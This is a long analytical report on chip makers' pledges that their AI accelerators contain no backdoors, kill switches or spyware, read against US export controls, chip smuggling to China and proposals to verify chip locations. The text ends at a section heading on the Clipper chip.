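# Chip makers' pledges against backdoors, kill switches and spyware in AI accelerators, and what regulation requires

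## AI accelerators, export controls and the pressure on chip makers

In August 2025 Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, said publicly that its products contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and never will. A backdoor is a deliberately built way to bypass a system's normal access controls, usually without the owner's knowledge. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. Spyware is software or circuitry that collects and sends out information about a user without the user's knowledge and consent. Other chip makers have made similar public pledges.

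These pledges arise from a dispute between the United States and China. The United States requires a licence to sell the most capable AI chips to China, but smugglers take them there anyway, and some American legislators want a way to locate exported chips remotely. Chinese regulators suspect that American chips already contain such a feature, or a worse one. The promises a chip maker can truthfully make depend on how its chips work and what the law requires of the companies that sell them.

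### The layers of an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and using AI, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), whose design descends from chips that drew images for video games. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while a GPU spreads thousands of them over many small compute units, which draw on fast memory in the same package. The H100, a model that comes up often in the dispute, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, and a typical server holds eight H100s.

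The buyer of an H100 owns the hardware but writes very little of the code that makes it run. Control circuits, firmware, a driver and management software sit between the compute units and the owner's program, and any of them could contain a backdoor or kill switch.

Besides its compute units, Nvidia's H100 contains several small control processors. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out what three of them do. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the code that loads after it. The GPU System Processor initialises the chip and manages its resources. The Secure Processor has sole access to a secret key that Nvidia burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture. The key is different for every chip and can't be changed later. Keys derived from such built-in secrets let the chip sign a proof of its identity and the firmware it runs.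 Engineers call this remote attestation, and a leading proposal for checking where chips are located builds on it. Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so a backdoor in the silicon would have to be there when the chip left the factory.

Firmware is the maker's low-level software that runs on the chip itself. When an H100 starts, the driver sends it Nvidia's firmware, and the Foundation Security Processor verifies Nvidia's digital signature before letting the code run. Nvidia can therefore replace the firmware, but an owner or a thief cannot substitute their own. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of Nvidia's driver manual, the files come with the driver, and GPUs that have a System Processor use them by default for start-up and management work that the driver used to do on the server's main processor. Firmware that does this work could in principle refuse to start the chip. A maker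 could add such a refusal years after the sale if the owner installed the update.

The driver runs on the server's main processor and passes work from programs to the chip. Nvidia has published the source code for the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's core, but it releases the part that AI programs call directly, which belongs to its CUDA software, only as compiled binaries. Administrators also have management software, such as the nvidia-smi utility, which reports on the state of a chip. They can also use the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that they can reach over the network. Management software handles telemetry, which is operating data, such as temperature, load or errors, that a device reports to its owner or maker.

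Outsiders can read only some of Nvidia's chip software. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University added logging to the open driver code, loaded modified libraries to observe the closed software as it ran, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Even with the hardware in their own laboratory, they had to infer what the firmware does from the messages that go in and out. They could not establish which control processor switches on the chip's protected mode and signs its attestation reports, because they found one processor named in a conference talk and another in the patents. They argue that the difference does not matter for security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. It matters more to someone who wants to confirm that the chip has no hidden function.

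### Export controls and what happens after a sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers American export controls. In October 2022 it introduced the first controls on high-performance AI chips, which require a licence to send chips above certain performance thresholds to China. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to fit under the limits. They were basically the restricted A100 and H100 with slower connections for moving data in and out, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). BIS extended the controls to these chips in 2023, and Nvidia followed with a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of them, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI,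 a research institute that tracks AI computing.

The controls apply to transactions, and a chip may go through many. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them and many more to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, whose machines may then pass through a distributor and one or more resellers. Diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed, usually happens somewhere along this chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains who is liable for it. Foreign resellers are liable under American law, though BIS may find it hard to enforce the law against them. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, which reads "knowledge" somewhat broadly, a seller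 must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out.

BIS knows a good deal about chips when they are exported but little about what happens to them afterwards. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, and BIS can consult those filings along with licence applications. These records cover what was exported over time, but not what is in a given building today. BIS requires inventory logs only from certain approved overseas data centres, which report twice a year. For any other site it has to send someone to look, and a determined smuggler can prepare for the visit. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men with links to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for the missing machines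 during an inspection, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Regulators tend to learn of diversion late. In the prosecutions that *5G CATS* (2026) reviews, investigators pieced the routes together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. In one such case, the owner of a Californian server business was arrested on 1 October 2026; the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the design of the controls, which rely on compliance being verifiable after the sale but provide no way to verify it. Proposals to build a location check into the chip respond to this gap.

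### How many chips smugglers have moved

The main estimate of AI chip smuggling to China in 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their range is 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year.

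Grunewald and Fist estimated the number of smuggled chips with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain quantity, compute the total, and repeat this many times to get a range of outcomes. They modeled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and re-export some of the chips. Grunewald and Fist took the inputs from press investigations where they could. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

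Epoch AI later estimated, over a longer period, that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI computing power. It combines two calculations, one based on known cases of chips leaving legitimate channels and the other on the size of the grey market inside China. The two roughly agree, but the market calculation borrows much of its method from Grunewald and Fist, so it does little to confirm their result independently.

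The case-based calculation depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, which account for about nine tenths of the alleged volume. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the roughly 136,000 GPUs that the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 or so that Nvidia found at its sites. The missing chips may not all be in China, and the model allows for that. The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI tries detection rates from 10% to 80% of cases. Trade statistics also point to smuggling. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* series reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

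These numbers leave the scale of diversion uncertain by a factor of five or more, but they make it hard to argue that diversion is negligible, and that was enough to prompt Congress to act.

### Opposite demands in the summer of 2025

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would require location verification, a check that a chip is in or near its declared location, on exported high-performance AI chips. In June Grunewald and Fist recommended a similar measure, under which BIS could make it a condition of an export licence that owners abroad periodically prove that their chips are not in China. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published on 23 July, recommended that the Commerce Department and White House officials explore with industry the use of new and existing location features on advanced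 chips to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern.

Nvidia was then trying to return to the Chinese market, since the administration had just reversed its restriction on the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over alleged backdoor risks in that chip. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track a user's location or be shut down remotely. On 5 August Nvidia replied that there are no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips.

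Both governments were arguing about much the same function, one that reveals where a chip is. For BIS, a signed reply that places a chip in Singapore is evidence against diversion, but the same sort of reply from a Chinese buyer's chip tells an American company, and perhaps the American government, where the buyer's computers are. Nvidia had reason to reassure China that no such function existed while American legislators were drafting a requirement to build one.

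### The position in December 2026

By the end of 2026, American regulation had expanded from where chips are located to who uses them. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced accelerators, but they could rent time on accelerators in data centres elsewhere, and Southeast Asian countries became leading importers. In November BIS issued an interim final rule against such rentals, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout, because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" in federal documents.

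Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo access to a significant amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 H100s. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later begins to serve such customers above the threshold. Separately, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

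The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service lay outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently on the premise that it lacked the power. A location check would do little to enforce the rule, because an accelerator can be at its declared location in a Malaysian data centre while a company in Shenzhen uses it remotely. BIS relies on the data centre's customer records to detect such use.

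Nvidia responded on 30 November with a compliance programme. The journalist Andrew Moran reported that the programme will require foreign neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators, to confirm the location of their chips through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring system that Nvidia introduced in 2025. The company also promised to support legislation that would authorise the new rule.

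Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said the diversion happened far down the supply chain, among the customers of customers, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought would divert them. That wording is close to the legal test, which depends on what the seller knew. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of misleading the public with earlier statements that the company had found no evidence of diversion to China, and Huang denied lying.

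His account of Megaspeed showed how limited a seller's own checks can be. Chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up, he said, and Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to see all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. The technical check that Avellar and Grunewald describe would have had trouble with those boxes too. It times a chip's replies to trusted servers, so it works only once the chip is running and connected to a network.

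On the day of the hearing, the Chip Security Act was one of several chip export bills before Congress, and members of both parties wanted to act before the end of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

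## What Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Huawei have said

Nvidia made its best-known pledge in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post published in English and Chinese on 5 August 2025, sixteen months before Huang's Senate hearing. It appeared under the name of David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber had earlier spent more than ten years in technology and security roles for the US government, according to Nvidia's *Posts by David Reber Jr*. Wary officials in Beijing might well have noticed this background.

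In a post of only a few hundred words, Reber denies that Nvidia's present chips contain certain features, gives his opinion of what chips should contain, makes something like a promise about the future, and exempts some kinds of software. He often combines these in one sentence, but they can fail separately. His denial was either true or false when he made it, whereas Congress could reject his opinion about policy even if he holds it sincerely.

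### Nvidia's post, claim by claim

"NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," Reber writes near the start. Only the words "do not" are a denial. He repeats the denial in his closing paragraph, changing "GPUs" to "chips" and adding spyware. Nvidia also makes network chips and general-purpose processors, so the closing version covers more of its products. Neither version is limited to AI accelerators. Reber opens by listing places where Nvidia's GPUs are used, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles. He mentions neither China nor the H20, the chip that the Chinese regulator had asked about. He refers to the regulator's concern only by remarking that some people suspect such controls already exist.

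Nvidia first replied to the Chinese summons that its products had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025), a Reuters story. That reply did not rule out a backdoor that worked only for someone at the machine. Within a week, Reber broadened the denial by dropping the qualification about remote access.

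Reber mentions spyware only in the title and closing lines. He explains at length why backdoors and kill switches are bad engineering, but he doesn't describe what spyware in a chip would be or how a customer could tell that it was absent. The gap is awkward because the Chinese complaint was partly about tracking, and of the three terms, spyware comes closest to describing a chip that reports its location without its owner's knowledge.

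Reber comes closest to defining a kill switch when he describes the proposals he opposes as controls that can remotely disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". On that wording, a shutdown function that Nvidia announced in its documentation and customers accepted in their contracts might not count. He also writes that there is no such thing as a good "secret" backdoor, so his denial is clearest about hidden features. But he also likens a kill switch to a dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold, and a driver would object to that even if the dealer had mentioned it at the time.

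Most of the post argues that chips should not have backdoors or kill switches. Reber argues that hackers would find and use any built-in access, and that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. His main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted after its introduction in 1993. That example is hard to reconcile with his claim that until recently everyone agreed that companies should fix vulnerabilities and not create them, because the Clipper chip was a government plan to build access in.

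Reber addressed his opinion to Washington and argued against a remote off switch, but legislators there mainly wanted a location check, the focus of the Chip Security Act. According to a BusinessLIVE headline, Nvidia was urging the United States against location verification, a phrase Reber never uses. The inference is reasonable, since he condemns all "hard-coded, single-point controls" in a section heading. But a chip can report its location and keep working, so his analogy of a car with a remote-controlled brake is not an argument against location checks.

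Reber ends the post by restating that Nvidia's chips have no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and then adds: "That's not how trustworthy systems are built — and never will be." Grammatically, "never will be" is a general statement about how people build trustworthy systems. Reber does not write anywhere in the post that Nvidia will or will not do a particular thing. People usually read the line as a promise that Nvidia will never put such features in its chips, and Nvidia presumably wanted them to, but a buyer who tried to hold the company to that promise in 2030 would have to argue from the passage's tone as well as its text.

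Reber makes the exception in a section on software. Some advocates of a GPU kill switch had pointed to phones, which owners can locate or erase remotely. Reber answers that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He says Nvidia's own software handles diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching with the user's knowledge and consent. Monitoring and bug reporting can involve telemetry, so the exception allows operating data to leave a customer's machine if the customer has agreed. This is a sensible distinction, and it matches the ordinary meaning of spyware.

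Patches, which Reber lists as benign, could add a location check or make a chip refuse to start. Customers who install an update have agreed to it, but they usually can't read its code. Reber describes Nvidia's software as open and transparent, which is only partly right, since much of it is closed.

Nvidia's compliance programme of 30 November 2026 makes the previously optional Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas cloud providers, so that the Commerce Department can audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those customers know about the software and arguably consent to it when they buy, but they can no longer decline it and remain customers. Nvidia's denial is still accurate, since the software is neither hidden nor part of the chip, but Reber's exception was for software that the user chooses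 to run and controls. When legislators proposed tracking devices for AI hardware, Nvidia answered, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. That statement is still true after 30 November, but only because it includes the word "secret".

### What Reber left out

Some of the omissions are normal for a company blog. Reber offers no remedy, such as a refund or damages, if his denial proves false, but companies usually negotiate such terms in sales contracts. He also speaks only for Nvidia's chips, not for the servers that other companies build around them, whose designs Nvidia does not control. This limit still matters because a customer receives a whole server, and its baseboard management controller can typically switch the machine off. That feature is useful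 to the owner, but if someone else controlled it, it would have the same effect as a kill switch in the chip, and Nvidia's denial would still be true.

Reber also doesn't name any outside party that has examined Nvidia's firmware for hidden functions, or offer to let one examine it. Most companies wouldn't in a blog post, but the omission matters more here because he says good product security requires independent validation. The Chinese regulator doubted Nvidia's honesty, or worried about what the American government might make Nvidia do, and another assurance from Nvidia can't settle either concern.

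The missing definitions matter more here than they would in a post about ordinary security, because whether a location check is spyware, a backdoor or a compliance tool depends on how one defines those words and whether the owner knows about the check. Reber left the terms undefined and did not mention location verification, so he could reassure Chinese customers without ruling out the feature that American legislators had asked for. It is unclear whether he intended this. He may have thought the bills would fail, since, according to BusinessLIVE, no technical requirements for the check existed when he wrote.

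Reber is also vague about firmware, which Nvidia can replace after the sale. He mostly discusses hardware, describing controls that are "hard-coded" or "hardwired" and a flaw that is permanent. His statement that "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips" presumably covers the firmware running on them at the time, but its loose wording leaves unclear whether it also covers later versions.

Reber writes that governments should never deliberately weaken critical infrastructure, but his most important omission is what Nvidia would do if Congress required a feature of the kind he condemns. Nvidia could comply and tell its customers, challenge the law in court, or stop exporting the affected chips. It could not lawfully sell them abroad without the feature. No company can promise to break the law, but it can state in advance that it would oppose such a requirement and disclose any feature it had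 to add. A statement like this, which Intel has published, would have been more useful than another denial to a buyer in China, whose worry is that Washington might pressure an American supplier.

### Intel and the Management Engine

Intel faced similar suspicions a decade earlier over its Management Engine, a small separate computer built into nearly all its chipsets since 2008. The Management Engine runs its own firmware, which only Intel can sign, and stays on whenever the motherboard has power, even if the computer is off. Businesses use it to manage office computers remotely through a program called Active Management Technology.

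According to TechRepublic, the security researcher Damien Zammit said in 2016 that the component could read the computer's memory without the main processor detecting it and could send and receive network traffic past the operating system's firewall. He also said that nobody outside Intel had seen its code. Slashdot's *Is the 'Secret' Chip In Intel CPUs Really That Dangerous?* reported that an Intel spokesperson confirmed the company did not share the source code and said the component was proprietary and "very secure".

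Steve Grobman, a chief technology officer at Intel, gave a fuller answer on the company's security blog. "Intel does not put back doors in its products," he wrote, adding that its products do not give Intel control of or access to a computer without "the explicit permission of the end user". He also wrote that Intel takes no part in efforts to make technology less secure. His denial is more exact than Reber's because it specifies whose access he is denying and what would make it acceptable. However, his sentence on access covers only Intel and does not exclude access by someone who exploits a flaw in the engine.

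That risk was real, and news of a vulnerability in Active Management Technology alarmed security specialists in May 2017. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) explains that they were alarmed because an attacker who compromised the engine would control the machine, which would make the engine a backdoor whatever Intel had intended. TechRepublic's writer doubted that Intel had meant any harm, but he already called the engine a backdoor, defining the term as any method of bypassing a system's normal authentication. He and Grobman disagreed mostly about what counts as a backdoor, and partly about facts that only Intel could check.

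The "secret kill switch" in The Register's headline is an undocumented setting that turns off Intel's Management Engine. The computer keeps working without the engine, so this is different from the kill switch in the Nvidia dispute. Three researchers at Positive Technologies, a security company in Moscow, found the setting. Its name, HAP, comes from the High Assurance Platform, a security framework that the NSA developed. Intel said that it had made the change for equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the government programme, had tested it only to a limited extent, and did not officially support it.

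This case does not contradict Grobman's denial, because a switch that disables a risky component gives nobody access. It does weaken the common assumption among buyers that a maker's documentation lists everything its chips can do. Customers with a government programme had asked Intel for the function, Intel left it out of its public documentation, and outsiders learned of it only when researchers took the firmware apart. A Chinese official could easily see this as a reason to distrust Intel's documentation. The setting also let the American programme switch off a component that most other customers could not. Privacy advocates at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that users should be able to disable the engine or replace its firmware with a minimal version that outsiders could audit.

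### Intel's policies and its answer to China

Intel later wrote its position on backdoors into its product security policy. As of May 2024, the policy prohibits any intentional step to allow "undocumented device access", to expose sensitive device information or to bypass security features. It lists backdoors as an example of undocumented access, which in effect defines them and implies that access Intel documents is not a backdoor. Under this wording, the main functions of Intel's Management Engine are not backdoors, though its code remains secret. A location check required by American law would not be a backdoor either if Intel described it in a manual.

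The policy's next sentence addresses the question Reber left open. Intel says it always complies with the laws of the countries where it does business, but would "vigorously oppose" any law that tried to compel it to include undocumented access. So if such a law passed despite its opposition, Intel would comply. This is more informative than "never will be" because it shows customers the limit of the promise.

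Steven Rodgers, Intel's general counsel, had set out the reasoning in an undated essay, written during the dispute over whether the police should be able to read encrypted communications. He writes that Intel has long had a policy that "we do not ... design backdoors for access into our products". He makes the familiar argument that criminals would exploit any access point, and two others that bear on exported chips. One is that a mandate in one country does not reach products made elsewhere, so the people it targets can switch to those. The other is that if the American government dictates how companies design their technology, they will find it harder to refuse similar demands from other governments, and may lose access to some markets. The H20 dispute partly supports his argument, since China summoned Nvidia while the American location check was still a proposal.

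Rodgers also points to the US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires certain telecoms providers to build in the means for lawful interception. The Act did not make companies weaken the security of their customers' own devices, and Rodgers treats this as a deliberate choice by Congress. He complains that the Justice Department and the FBI later asked the courts for powers that Congress had withheld, which is more evidence against Reber's claim that nobody questioned the principle until recently.

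Intel's best-known pledge is about security flaws rather than backdoors. In January 2018 researchers at Google disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the way processors work ahead on instructions, which could let a program read data it had no right to see. Reber cites the response to these flaws as an example of industry and government at their best. On 11 January Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich (2018), promised customers in *Security First Pledge* that Intel would issue updates by 15 January for at least 90% of the processors it had introduced in the previous five years, and for the rest by the end of the month. He also promised that Intel would report on its progress, disclose significant vulnerabilities publicly and pay for more outside research into security threats.

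Krzanich could make such exact promises because he was talking about accidental flaws that other people had already found. Anyone could count the updates on 16 January to check whether Intel had kept its word. A pledge that a chip contains no hidden function can't be checked that way. Companies sometimes treat accidental flaws and deliberate hidden functions as one subject, and the Security-First Pledge is easy to cite in a dispute about backdoors, but a promise to fix mistakes quickly does not rule out a feature that the maker added on purpose. By January 2026 Intel had expanded the pledge into a page of five broad commitments, on matters such as incident response and secure design. The page has no counterpart to the policy's clause on compelled access. The policy is a separate document, so this doesn't mean that Intel had withdrawn the clause, but a customer who read only the pledge would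 not learn of it.

On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the state, accused Intel of constantly harming the country's security and interests. According to a Reuters story carried by CNN (2024), the group claimed that the operating systems embedded in all Intel processors were vulnerable to backdoors created by the NSA. It named Intel's Xeon server processors, which Chinese state-linked agencies had been ordering for AI work, and recommended a security review of everything Intel sells in China. The Cyberspace Administration would conduct any such review. In 2023 this regulator had barred operators of key infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, and it summoned Nvidia nine months after the accusation against Intel.

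Intel replied the next day. According to Pandaily's *Intel Responds to Accusations of “Cybersecurity Threat” Warned by Chinese Authorities*, the company said that it strictly complies with the laws where it does business, puts safety and quality first, and would keep in touch with the authorities to clear up any doubts. It did not say that its products contain no backdoors, although Grobman had said eight years earlier that the same component had none, and Intel's own policy would have supported saying so again.

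Intel did not explain the choice. It may have thought a statement about quality was enough because the association had mixed its backdoor claim with complaints about ordinary faults, such as the instability of some recent desktop processors. It may also have feared that flatly contradicting a state-linked body would make a formal review more likely, when more than a quarter of its revenue in the previous year came from China. Nvidia flatly denied the accusation it faced in 2025, which came from the regulator itself. Intel's cautious wording could still worry Chinese readers, because it said the company obeys the law wherever it operates, and that includes United States law.

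### AMD

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in data-centre GPUs, has published very little on the subject. Since about 2013 its processors have included the Platform Security Processor, a component much like Intel's Management Engine. It manages start-up and watches for security events. Critics have worried that it could serve as a backdoor, and AMD has refused requests to publish its code.

AMD's clearest statement is a short one that a spokesman, Michael Silverman, sent to a technology news site. Two security specialists had alleged that the big chip makers build backdoors into PC processors, and both said they had working demonstrations. According to TweakTown's *AMD responds to hardware backdoor allegations*, Silverman replied that security was a key priority, that AMD had been putting security features into its silicon for many years, and that there was no reason for the "unfounded speculation".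 He rejected the allegation without saying what AMD's chips do or do not contain. His statement was about PC processors, and AMD appears to have made no equivalent statement about its AI accelerators.

AMD has had less reason to speak, since the Chinese regulator singled out a Nvidia chip and Nvidia dominates the market. AMD's silence is not evidence that it is hiding something. But the American location proposals cover high-performance AI chips in general, and AMD's customers would have no public commitment to cite if the company changed its products.

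### Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, faced the same suspicion from the United States. In 2019 the Trump administration was pressing American allies to keep Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks, arguing that China could use it for surveillance. Huawei denied that its work posed any risk of espionage or sabotage and said it was independent of the Chinese government, according to the BBC's *Huawei says willing to sign 'no-spy' agreements*.

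At a conference in London on 14 May, Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, said that the company was willing to sign agreements with governments, including the British one, committing it to make equipment to a "no-spy, no-back-doors standard". Churchill and Gan (2019), in *Huawei stamps 'no-spy agreements' amid US pressure on allies over 5G fears*, describe this as a readiness to put such provisions into its government contracts. Three weeks later in Shenzhen, when a reporter asked about the United States, Liang said that the company would sign with any country, according to the American public radio station WRVO (2019). The station also noted similar proposals to Britain and Germany.

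Unlike a blog post, an agreement of this kind has a second party. Before signing, a government could ask what Huawei meant by a backdoor and write a right of inspection into the text. If it later found a breach, it could cancel the contract or claim damages. Huawei was also in a better position than most to offer evidence, because a British centre was already examining its code. How useful the agreements would have been depends on details that Liang did not settle in his public remarks. A promise not to spy is also hard to enforce if the other side can't detect spying.

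Critics' main objection was that a 2017 Chinese intelligence law requires companies to cooperate with the government, as CircleID's *Huawei Says They Are Willing to Sign No-Spy Agreements With Governments* (2019) reported. On this view, a contract with London would not protect anyone if Beijing ordered Huawei to help with surveillance. Liang's offer was about telecoms equipment and came before Huawei's Ascend processors became the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's accelerators, but the objection would apply to those chips as well.

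It would also apply to Nvidia. The Chinese law was already in force and imposed a general duty, while in August 2025 the American location check was a proposal for one specific function. But in both cases, the maker may be honest about its chips and still answer to a government that a foreign buyer does not trust. Of the statements in the table below, only Intel's product security policy openly addresses that possibility.

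| Maker | Date | Denial | Promise | Exception | Offer of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5 August 2025 | No backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips | "Never will be", about how people build trustworthy systems | Optional software that the user controls | None, though Reber praises independent validation |
| Intel (Grobman and a spokesperson) | Mid-2016 | No backdoors, and no access for Intel without permission | None | Access that the end user explicitly permits | None; Intel keeps the source code private |
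| Intel (Rodgers) | Undated | Intel does not design backdoors into its products | None specific; opposes government design mandates | Lawful government requests for information | None |
| Intel (Security-First Pledge) | 11 January 2018 | None; the subject is accidental flaws | Updates for 90% of recent processors within days | Customers' priorities decide the order for older products | Progress reports and public disclosure of significant flaws |
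| Intel (product security policy) | As of May 2024 | Company rules prohibit undocumented access | To "vigorously oppose" any law compelling such access | Compliance with the law of each country | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| Intel (reply in China) | 17 October 2024 | None explicit | To keep in touch with the authorities | None | Willingness to clear up the authorities' doubts |
| AMD | Undated | Calls the allegations "unfounded speculation" | None | None | None |
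| Huawei | May and June 2019 | No risk of espionage or sabotage from its work | To sign no-spy, no-backdoor agreements with governments | None | None in the offer itself; a British centre was already examining its code |

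## Backdoors and the argument that none can be safe

Reber did not define "backdoor", and other definitions disagree on whether a backdoor must be hidden. BusinessWorld, reporting on the post in August 2025, called it a hidden method of bypassing normal authentication or security controls. A TechRepublic writer, discussing Intel's Management Engine, did not require the method to be hidden.

A "backdoor" usually means access that someone built on purpose, that bypasses the controls other people have to pass, and that the system's owner does not know about. People often drop the secrecy requirement. Engineers have used the word for mechanisms that a government announced publicly, including the Clipper chip, which is Nvidia's own example.

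### What sets a backdoor apart

A flaw like Spectre is not a backdoor, because nobody meant to put it there. Intent matters a great deal to a customer deciding whether to trust the maker again, but less to the victim of an attack, since an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. Outsiders also struggle to establish intent, because an engineer could disguise a backdoor as a mistake.

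Makers deliberately build in management and debugging interfaces, some of which give complete control of a machine. A server's baseboard management controller is one, but the maker describes it in the manual and the owner sets the password, so anyone who uses it passes through the normal controls. The same interface becomes a backdoor if somebody adds a password that the owner doesn't know about. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) reports that intruders hid such a password in the login-checking code of firewalls from Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment.

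Signed updates are harder to classify. Because only Nvidia can sign firmware for an H100, the company already has more power over the chip than many backdoors would give it. The update channel is not itself a backdoor, since customers know about this power and the signature check is the normal control, but it could deliver one. Nvidia could put hidden access into a release, perhaps because a government compelled it to, and so could a thief with its signing key. Customers would install the release as a routine update. When Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, it is partly describing how it has used its signing power, which it keeps after the sale.

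### Nvidia's argument in steps

Reber does not set out his argument as a chain of premises, but it is roughly that secret access to a chip is a weakness, that other people will find it, and that a weakness in hardware can't be fully repaired after the sale. He concludes that nobody should build such access, whatever the reason for wanting it.

For a chip's owner, secret access is a weakness almost by definition, because it lets in someone the owner has not approved. A designer could reply that only people who hold the key can exploit it. American intelligence agencies use the term NOBUS, for "nobody but us", for access that nobody else can use. Cryptographers can design such access, at least on paper. But the key then becomes worth stealing, and the security of every chip depends on how well one organisation protects it. A well-guarded key is a much smaller weakness than a fixed password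 that works for anyone who learns it, but it is still a weakness.

The claim that others will find a backdoor is too strong. The public record includes only backdoors that somebody found, so it can't show how many stay hidden. An outsider who finds one may also understand the mechanism perfectly but lack the key needed to use it. It is more defensible to say that a maker can't count on keeping the access to itself for as long as the chips are in service. That weaker claim is enough to support Nvidia's argument, since some of its GPUs are inside medical scanners.

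Reber's claim about permanence is strong for functions wired into the silicon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which examines ways to check that countries keep to rules on AI development, warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. But Spectre and Meltdown, Reber's own example, were flaws in processor design, and Intel still responded with updates. A maker can also remove access it put in firmware by issuing an update, if it is willing and the owner installs it. The claim is therefore weak for functions in software, which is where Nvidia has put its own location check.

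Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Governments that ask for access expect benefits such as evidence against criminals or smugglers, and they may think those benefits justify a small weakness. Reber answers that the harm to the American economy and national security would be irreparable, but he offers little evidence beyond one precedent from the 1990s.

### The Clipper chip

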